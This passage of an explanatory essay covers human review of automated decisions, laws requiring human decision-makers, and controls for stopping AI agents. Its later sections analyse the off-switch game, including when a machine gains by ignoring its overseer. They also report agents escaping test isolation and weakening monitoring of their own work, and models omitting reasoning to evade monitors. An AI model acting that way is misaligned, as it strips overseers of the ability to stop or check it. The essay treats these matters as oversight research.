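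The same researchers published a successor in October 2026 that covers only generative AI. AI agents largely carried out the study. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with an AI outperformed people without one by 0.53 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with an AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without one. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

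These results are consistent with each other. Suppose doctors get 60 cases in 100 right, an AI gets 80, and doctors who use the AI get 72. A hospital that relies on doctors would gain 12 correct diagnoses for every 100 cases by giving them the AI, but one that already relies on the AI would lose 8 by letting doctors make the final decision.

The averages cover very different tasks, from writing to diagnosis, and the results vary widely. Comparing a team with whichever partner did better also makes the team look slightly worse than it is, because luck partly determines which partner does better in a given experiment. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of AI.

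One remedy is to let the machine decide the cases it is sure about and send the rest to people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested abilities such as factual knowledge, reading long documents and detecting deception. The model alone got 68.9 per cent right, and the combination got 69.3 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached nearly 78 per cent. The actual routing fell far short of this because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

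The questions that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. People working alone got 28.4 per cent of them right, and the AI got 37.7 per cent. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they got 38.3 per cent right. Most of this improvement came from questions the AI got right. On questions the AI got wrong, people improved by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

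The participants weren't specialists, and newer models are stronger, so the figures may not apply to a hospital or a court. But the experiment shows that sending the machine's hard cases to a human reviewer helps only when those cases are easier for the reviewer. One example is a housing file with a gap that the reviewer could fill with one telephone call.

### Designs that help

The Los Angeles researchers had more success with an assistant they built with the court's judges and lawyers. It uses language models to check each debt file against seven legal requirements, recommends an answer for each requirement, and highlights the passages or tables that support it. In a trial with 66 law students, reviewers with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster than those without it. The assistant helped most with requirements that involved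 a lot of searching, reducing errors by up to 62 per cent.

The highlighted evidence probably matters a good deal, because explanations in general have a mixed record. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, while the 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from an AI when it gave explanations. A reviewer can use a highlighted payment date to check whether the company sued within the four years the law allows, but she can't tell whether a model's score is right from a list of the factors that moved it. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations that people could check in this way reduced over-reliance.

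The students had more time than court staff. Most of the questions had definite answers, which the researchers took from a majority of three trained annotators, so the method should transfer well to checking whether a housing file supports the entry "not homeless". It would help less with deciding which of two homeless families should get priority.

Dividing the work between people and AI also looks promising. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause. In the housing office, a language model could find every mention of sleeping arrangements in a long file, and the officer could then ring the family about anything unclear.

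Many other proposals make sense in principle but have less evidence from real offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. For example, HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13 per cent in a University of Washington hiring experiment when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias. The effect is modest, and it is unclear whether a recruiter would still benefit months later.

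Having the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's answer should reduce automation bias, and it gives the office a record of what she would have done alone. It takes longer, though, because she has to work through every case herself. It would also have done little to help the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment, who lost money by ignoring advice. An office should find out whether its reviewers rely on the machine too much or too little before it adopts this method.

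Because real mistakes are rare, the office adds some files with known mistakes to the officer's queue to give her practice and measure how often she catches them. It removes these files before anyone loses a flat. If she spots 15 of 50, her estimated catch rate is 30 per cent, give or take 13 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot the fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known errors in training, and adds that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they get through.

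The value of a second reviewer depends on the rule for combining the two opinions. If two officers like the one in the first example make mistakes independently and either can override the software, they will correct 51 errors and spoil 88 correct decisions, leaving 137 errors. If both must agree to override it, they will correct only 9 errors but spoil about 2 correct decisions, leaving 93. Requiring agreement makes the pair slightly useful, even though each officer alone does harm, but most of the software's errors remain. Officers who have read the same misleading note will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller.

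### Conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It defines oversight as effective when it makes harms less likely and less severe. It also sets out five conditions that a housing office could measure, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it.

| Condition | Question | Possible measure |
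|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Does the officer have the facts that would reveal an error? | Share of known errors where the file contained a clue |
| She detects it | Does she notice those facts? | Share of planted clues that she marks |
| She interprets it correctly | Does she understand what they mean? | Share of marked clues that she explains correctly |
| She is able to act | Does she have the authority, skill and willingness? | Share of recognised errors that she tries to override |
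| Action is feasible | Is there a workable remedy in time? | Share of her overrides that take effect before the flats are let |

One weak condition can greatly reduce the share of errors a reviewer corrects. Suppose the file contains a clue for 90 per cent of the errors, and the officer notices 60 per cent of these clues. She interprets 80 per cent of those correctly, acts on 80 per cent of the errors she recognises, and acts in time in 90 per cent of those cases. Multiplying the five figures gives the share of errors she corrects, which is only 31 per cent even though no single figure is below 60. If better screens helped her notice 90 per cent of the clues, she would correct 47 per cent of the errors. Giving her more authority would help much less, because most of the loss occurs before she tries to act.

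Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In the housing office, an officer would correct individual cases as they arrive, an analyst would look for patterns and have the software changed, and a compliance officer would enforce the law and the council's contracts. The analyst is essential for detecting discrimination, because the officer cannot tell from seeing one woman refused how the system treats women. The framework includes a template for recording who does what. When the researchers applied it to hiring, they found that two people with the same oversight duty might each leave it to the other. The framework is therefore useful for planning, but they have not yet tested whether organisations that use it make fewer errors.

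The office can find out with fairly little work whether its review does more good than harm. If the officer overrides the software in 75 of 1,000 decisions, those 75 include all her corrections and all her wrong reversals. Two experienced caseworkers could decide those cases afresh, without seeing the software's answer or the officer's, and a third could settle disagreements. To estimate how many errors the officer misses, they would also need to review a random sample of the 925 decisions she left alone. Where nobody can tell the right answer from the file, as with bail, the institution can show staff the machine's advice in a random half of cases and compare the outcomes, as the researchers did in Dane County.

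## Laws that require a human decision-maker

The law may require an office to have human reviewers even if tests show that they don't improve its decisions. Laws in Europe and some American states either forbid organisations to leave certain decisions to software alone or let the affected person ask for a human review afterwards. Most of these laws regulate the part a human plays, not the quality of the resulting decisions. A court applying them must first determine which act counts as the decision.

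### When a machine's output counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

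The article, read literally, seems easy to avoid, because a decision is no longer solely automated if one person is involved at the end. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took roughly this position. It uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to calculate how likely someone is to repay a loan, and sells this score to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving an unfavourable report from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

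The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that position in December 2023. According to its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The effect was significant because a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as the German court that referred the case had found.

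The court also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. So where lenders rely this heavily on a score, producing it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains.

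The ruling depends heavily on how banks behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, considers it less clear that a score is itself a decision, and notes that the court relied on the German court's description of banking practice. If a bank's staff refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, that fits "almost all". It no longer fits if they read bank statements and lend to 400 of the 1,000, but the court set no threshold between the two. Because the court asked what happens to people with low scores, a bank can't avoid the ruling by showing that its staff also refuse many people with high ones.

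Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement made no difference where people followed the score in nearly every case. That reading is reasonable when one company sells the score to another. The argument about a gap is weaker when an organisation runs its own score, because it has both the information and the power to decide. The housing office would still have a problem, because nobody took a real part in refusing the 880 applicants whose files the officer never opened.

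Uber's case was simpler because the regulator found that no human was involved in the decisions. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took the case because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, and it fined the company 824,990,000 euros in August 2026. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", and considered the effect significant because a blocked driver can't earn anything through the platform.

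Uber disputes part of this and said it would appeal. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that no driver lost an account permanently without human review, and that drivers could challenge suspensions. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Comparing the fine to that number, which gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, is misleading because the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and the 126 exclude anyone suspended for suspected fraud. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover, not from the number of drivers. Uber has since stopped the practice, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated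 Deactivation*.

In newer laws, legislators try to define in advance what counts as a solely automated decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends the country's version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

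Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI law, covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, regardless of whether a person or a machine made it. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the choice. The law therefore covers a letting agent who picks tenants from the top of a computer's list, even if she thinks hard about every pick. This test seems to fit the way scores work in practice better than asking who decided, though it also covers many decisions where a person did most of the thinking.

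### What the human has to do

A law that requires a human decision-maker also has to specify what that person does, and being able to intervene in a case is very different from actually examining it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supplier could therefore comply fully with Article 14 and sell the system to an employer whose managers never use its oversight features. Whether the employer had broken the law would depend mostly on its own duties.

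California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Whether the technology does so depends on what the person reviewing its output does. Under the three-part test in Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

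If a reviewer does all of this, the technology has not replaced human decision-making and the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Otherwise the business must notify people beforehand, explain the system on request and usually let them opt out. Avoiding these duties gives a business good reason to employ a real reviewer, and equally good reason to merely claim that it has one.

Under the text of California's No Robo Bosses Act in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must have a human corroborate the decision with evidence such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

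The law's weak point is that it also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output. Suppose software gives a warehouse worker a low score because her scanner recorded 60 parcels an hour against a target of 100. Her manager opens the scanner log, sees 60, and has arguably corroborated the score. If the scanner kept failing and she had really packed 95, the log would contain the same mistake. An earlier draft required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. That would have dealt with the problem better. The final law still forbids using an output that the reviewer finds incomplete, but the manager is unlikely to discover the missing parcels from the log.

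The law also doesn't define "primarily". Legal 500's *California Enacts SB 947* (2026) reports that business groups pointed this out while the bill was going through the legislature. An employer that wants to avoid the duty can say the score was only one of several factors.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is the most demanding as written. The reviewer needs training, the authority to override, and enough information to understand the output's limits and main factors. She must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". In the warehouse, primary evidence might include the parcels themselves or a colleague who saw the scanner fail. But the business owes this review only after a decision has gone against someone and that person has asked for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm that refuses thousands of applicants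 a week will probably argue that individual reviews do not meet that standard.

### Which decisions the laws cover

| Law | Decisions covered | What triggers it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Solely automated decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Listed uses, including hiring, dismissal and credit scoring | Use of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
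| California privacy regulations | Finance, housing, education, work, health care | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Sole or primary reliance on a system | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Education, jobs, homes, finance, insurance, health care, essential public services | Output materially influences the decision | 1 January 2027 |
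| Italy, Decree 179, Article 41 | Final decisions on starting, changing or ending employment | Solely automated decision | 23 October 2026 |
| United Kingdom, 2025 Act | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | No meaningful human involvement | 2026 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that came into force that summer moved them to December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products under existing EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the December 2027 date face the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030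 regardless. A private employer could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027, leave it essentially unchanged, and stay outside Article 14 for years.

Colorado may also start enforcing its new law later than the official date. The US Department of Justice has joined a lawsuit against the state's original AI law, and in April 2026 the court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing either that law or its replacement. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for an injunction, and the plaintiff need not file that request until Colorado has finished its detailed rules. The new law is still valid, but a business that ignores it in its first weeks may face no action by the attorney general over decisions made in that period.

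The employment laws have gaps around hiring and platform work. Italy's decree covers the start of an employment relationship but excludes the search for and selection of candidates, even when software eliminates someone. The labour-law scholar Dagnino argues in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro* that this exclusion makes the decree less important in practice. The decree protects finalists, but most people whom an employer's software turns down never reach a final decision and have to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law. SB 947 excludes hiring. It also excludes gig and app-based workers, so it would not have helped drivers in California whose accounts Uber's software had blocked.

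Britain has gone furthest towards permitting automation. Under the old rule, as in the EU, an organisation needed one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision by software alone. The new articles replaced that rule after late January 2026, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Organisations may now generally make such decisions, but they must tell people about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old kind of restriction remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

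The British regulator's draft guidance is more cautious than the statute. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the regulator wants businesses to be careful about letting tools make final hiring decisions. The regulator also expects recruiters to test regularly for bias, with monthly reviews, and to tell candidates plainly that software is involved.

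### Whether people can give up the protection

Someone who would rather have a program than a harsh judge may want to waive the right to a human decision-maker. The GDPR allows this through explicit consent. But consent means little when an employer asks for it, because few people can safely refuse, and Dagnino notes that it normally doesn't count in relationships as unequal as employment. Italy has removed the doubt by making the employee's consent irrelevant. This protects people from signing the right away with the rest of their contract, but it also denies the choice to the occasional worker who has good reason to trust the software more than her boss.

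SB 947 has no exception for individual consent, but a union can waive the law in a collective agreement. The waiver must be explicit, and the agreement must protect workers from "algorithmic management". That is a sensible compromise, because a union has more bargaining power than one employee and can get something in return.

Some protections also apply only if the person asks for them, such as the opt-out in California's privacy regulations, the review in Colorado and human intervention in Britain. Where many people don't know their rights, as the Dutch survey of residents found, such rules will protect far fewer of them than a prohibition that applies automatically.

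### A dismissal approved in 20 seconds

Nadia works in a warehouse. In September 2027 the company's software scores her 31 out of 100 and recommends dismissing her. Her manager clicks "approve" 20 seconds later without opening her file, and the system records the time.

Suppose first that Nadia works in an EU country with no special rule of its own. Her employer will say that Article 22 doesn't apply because the manager made the decision. Nadia can reply that he took no genuine part in it. Logs showing that managers approve nearly every recommendation this quickly would help her. There is a precedent in a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which found that Uber's human review of several drivers accused of fraud was little more than symbolic. If Nadia wins that point, her employer may still argue that automatic dismissal was necessary for performing the contract. That would be difficult,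 since warehouses dismissed people before they had the software. Even if the argument succeeded, the employer would have to provide human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

If Nadia works in Italy, her employer can't use the contract argument. Dagnino identifies this restriction as the decree's main addition to Article 22. A person with "effective and autonomous" power must make the final decision, according to The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, and merely approving an output may not be enough. The employment lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano, quoted in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), says a company will have to show a real process behind the signature, with defined roles for whoever assesses and decides. If the company can't, the dismissal is void and Nadia is legally still employed.

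Under California's SB 947, Nadia would not have to prove that the manager relied on the score. Once someone has shown that the employer used the system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Both would be very hard to prove after a 20-second approval with no file open. The employer would also have had to give her written notice that a human had reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, so it would have either omitted the notice or sent her a false one. The civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the law along with public prosecutors, can order temporary relief while investigating. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, but the law does not make the dismissal void.

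In all three places, the employer could start again with a manager who reads the file, and might lawfully dismiss her the second time. The important difference would be that the manager had a chance to learn about the broken scanner.

### Signatures, records and liability

Sceptics say that these laws ensure only that a person signs off on the decision. An employer can comply by adding a person to the process, but nobody can see how hard that person thought, and the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect that they will catch the errors. Affected people then get the same decisions more slowly, with a reassuring statement that a human was involved.

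The penalties can make this worse. Suppose a proper check costs an employer 150 dollars of a manager's time. If the only risk of skipping it is a 500-dollar penalty, skipping saves money unless the chance of being caught is above 30 per cent. Few labour inspectors catch close to that share of violations. If skipping the check instead makes the dismissal void and costs the employer 15,000 dollars in back pay, the check is worth doing once the chance of losing the case is above 1 per cent. On this reasoning, Italy's rule should change employers' behaviour much more than California's basic penalty, even though California's rule describes the manager's task in more detail.

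Enforcement also depends on someone bringing cases. Colorado's law creates no new right for individuals to sue, and it gives businesses 60 days to fix many violations before the attorney general can act. It sets aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming that enforcement will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

But the laws also create evidence that would not otherwise exist. Businesses in Colorado must keep compliance records for at least three years. Employers in California must name a person the employee can contact, and must prove what their reviewer did. To defend its dismissals, a company will need to record which documents a manager opened and why he agreed with the score. Those records are useful to Nadia, arguably more so if her manager was careless.

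The laws also mostly place the legal burden on the right party. Green feared that oversight policies would shift blame from the officials who choose a system to the staff who operate it. But Uber rather than the employee on duty paid for the design of its system, and in Nadia's case the employer, not the manager who clicked, would bear any penalty or the consequences of a void dismissal. Colorado also divides fault for unlawful discrimination between the company that built a system and the company that used it, and generally voids contracts in which one agrees to cover the other's liability. These laws don't stop an employer from disciplining the manager.

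The sceptics are right about laws that require only a human's presence, but much less so about laws that overturn a decision unless the employer can prove what the human did. There is still little evidence of how these laws work in practice. Uber was fined for having no human involved, which is far easier to prove than a human's carelessness, and the fine is being challenged. Most of the American rules do not yet apply.

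Even a well-enforced rule may not improve decisions, since a manager can spend an hour on Nadia's file and still reach the wrong conclusion. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could partly fill this gap by asking employers how many planted mistakes their reviewers caught in tests, as well as for the name of the person who signed.

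## Stopping and overriding systems that act on their own

The manager who approved Nadia's dismissal could have spent longer than 20 seconds on it, but nobody can read every step of an agent that takes hundreds of steps a minute. People who use such an agent therefore depend heavily on being able to stop it. Wiener explained in 1960 that this ability might be useless, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it went about it. Criticism then comes too late, just as a car may hit a wall before a slow driver reacts. Wiener also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. The boy might have drowned if he had had to search his master's books for the right spell.

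Suppose the benefits manager's agent starts emailing a false debt notice every ten seconds. The first complaints reach her after five hours, when the agent has sent 1,800 notices. Her staff need two more hours to work out that the complaints have a common cause, and in that time the agent sends another 720. She then presses a stop button that takes 35 seconds to work, and three more notices go out. An instant button would have prevented those three, while learning of the problem after two and a half hours instead of five would have prevented 900.

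Stopping the agent may also do harm. If nobody in the office can still calculate a benefit by hand, the manager may have to leave a faulty agent running so that families get paid at all. Control over a running system therefore requires people who can notice a problem, understand it well enough to decide what to do, stop the system, and manage without it.

### Why a machine might accept being stopped

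A stop button is no use if the system works around it. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even if no one programmed it to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The machine in the model aims at whatever is good for one person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off. Switching off has a value of 0.

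Suppose a machine can take an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 on average. If the person always knows which case she is in, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for her to decide yields 0.8 × 10, or 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

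Real people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting yields 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. When e exceeds one third, this is less than 4, and the machine does better by ignoring her. Ignoring her is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

Their own model assumes that people err less when more is at stake. If she wrongly stopped the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allowed the much more harmful one 12 per cent of the time, waiting would yield about 5.4, which is still better than acting.

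The machine's confidence matters as much as the person's skill. If the machine assigns a good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate. Waiting is therefore worse if she errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. Designers can't solve this by making the machine highly uncertain about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a machine that is too uncertain always defers and is too inefficient to be useful.

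The most serious objection is that the machine in the game already aims at the person's good. Developers train language-model agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and nobody has shown that this training gives them the same aim. If an agent in effect pursues a high score, being switched off lowers the score, and the agent learns nothing useful from the person's decision. The game is better read as advice to designers than as a description of agents now in use.

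Even a machine with the right goal may estimate the odds wrongly. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 0.8, the machine's estimate is 0.99, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The machine calculates an expected value of 9.7 for acting and 8.9 for waiting for the person's decision, so it acts. At the true odds, acting has an expected value of 4 and waiting 6.8. People most need the off switch when the machine's estimates are wrong, but those estimates can lead it to bypass the switch. Moor's argument for driverless cars that nobody can override avoids this problem only because it relies on accident figures, not on the car's own estimates.

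Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person is the machine's only source of information in their game. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats what the person communicates as a signal about preferences the machine can't see, and shows that she has no incentive to lie.

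For decisions about people, the game leaves out the person affected. The benefits agent would weigh what is good for the manager. If she wants money recovered and doesn't care whether the debts are false, the agent could defer to her perfectly and still send claimants false debts, and the claimants would have no way to switch it off.

### Limits set in advance

An organisation can avoid relying on the agent's cooperation by restricting what the agent can do. The benefits agent might have permission to draft notices and read wage records, but not to deduct money from anyone's payments.

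Spending caps have to cover totals as well as single actions. An agent limited to debts below 500 pounds can still raise 2,000 debts of 400 pounds each, or 800,000 pounds in all. A cap of 10,000 pounds a day would stop it after 25 of these debts, however fast it worked. OpenAI similarly argues that when agents run for hours, days or weeks, controls that block or approve one action at a time can miss what the whole series is meant to achieve.

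Delays before irreversible acts give people back some of the time that Wiener thought they would lose. The office could hold each deduction for 14 days and tell the claimant at once, since she knows best whether she earned the money. It could still pay claimants immediately, because only acts that could do serious harm need a delay. Delays don't work where waiting is itself dangerous, as with a sepsis alarm.

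Limits help only if the agent can't get round them. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got past restrictions meant to isolate them and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, ABC News reported in October. An organisation should therefore have more than one limit or monitor, and put them where the agent has no permission to change them.

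According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Each model runs with restricted privileges inside a virtual machine, and a further barrier cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps.

### Halting in practice

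On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training reached the live internet, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, was based on the assumption that this could not happen. The safety case also relied on monitoring to detect any successful attempt.

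The monitoring detected the problem, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to, and they were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. People noticed the problem quickly and had the power to stop the run, so most of the delay seems to have come from confusion about what should happen next.

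In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identifier, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised. If a researcher or a monitoring system has cancelled the job, the job gets no more output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in this software because it is more central and uniform than the code for individual jobs, which is a poor place for a safety mechanism because researchers write and change it all the time. The check therefore works even if a job doesn't respond to an order to shut down.

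According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also ends if Control Room itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. Under rules from August, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, it expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the incident would run for an hour, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total.

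The best feature of the August rule is that a job pauses by default if reviewers remain unsure, whereas in September the run continued. If there are many false alarms, this default will interrupt many jobs needlessly, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the alerts that led to stops were false. Monitoring also adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

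OpenAI has managed without some of its systems for a while. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed one stage of training and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. These pauses slowed research but did not cut off a service that people relied on, whereas a hospital that runs its emergency department on a model can't close for 11 days while engineers fix the model.

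### Systems that are harder to watch

Developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

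Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better than earlier models at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers instruct them to. In simulated tests, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) points out that the finding about omitted reasoning comes from tests with explicit instructions, and that the institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

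These results don't show that newer models do more harm. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Suppose an old model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10 per cent of those cases, while a new one misbehaves in one task in 4,000 and the monitor misses 40 per cent. In both cases, one task in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But with the new model, people depend more on its good behaviour and less on their own ability to catch misbehaviour. They are also less able to check how well it behaves, because they estimate how often it misbehaves largely from the cases they catch.

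### Losing the ability to manage without the machine

People can lose skills when a machine does part of their work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, where 19 experienced doctors had started using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

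A fall of about a fifth within months is worrying, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so different patients or busier doctors may explain it. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, so patients may still be better off. If the AI raised detection by 5 percentage points when it was on, and lost skill lowered detection by 6 points when it was off, patients would gain on average as long as the AI was on more than 55 per cent of the time. The doctors would still be less prepared for the AI to break down, and perhaps less able to spot growths that it missed.

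Gaube and colleagues list taking over when a system fails among the ways oversight can reduce harm, and add that the person must know enough about the situation to take over safely. Working regularly without the machine helps with this. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI, though it would have to weigh what doctors gain from the practice against the growths they might miss in those patients.

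Some fallbacks don't depend on human skill. Suppose the benefits office pays 50,000 families a week, and a fault makes the software wrongly refuse 2,000 of them. If staff can process only 20,000 cases by hand, switching the software off would leave 30,000 families unpaid, so the manager has good reason to keep it running. But she could instead switch it off and repeat last week's payments. If only 1,000 families' circumstances change in a typical week, this would do less harm than the fault.

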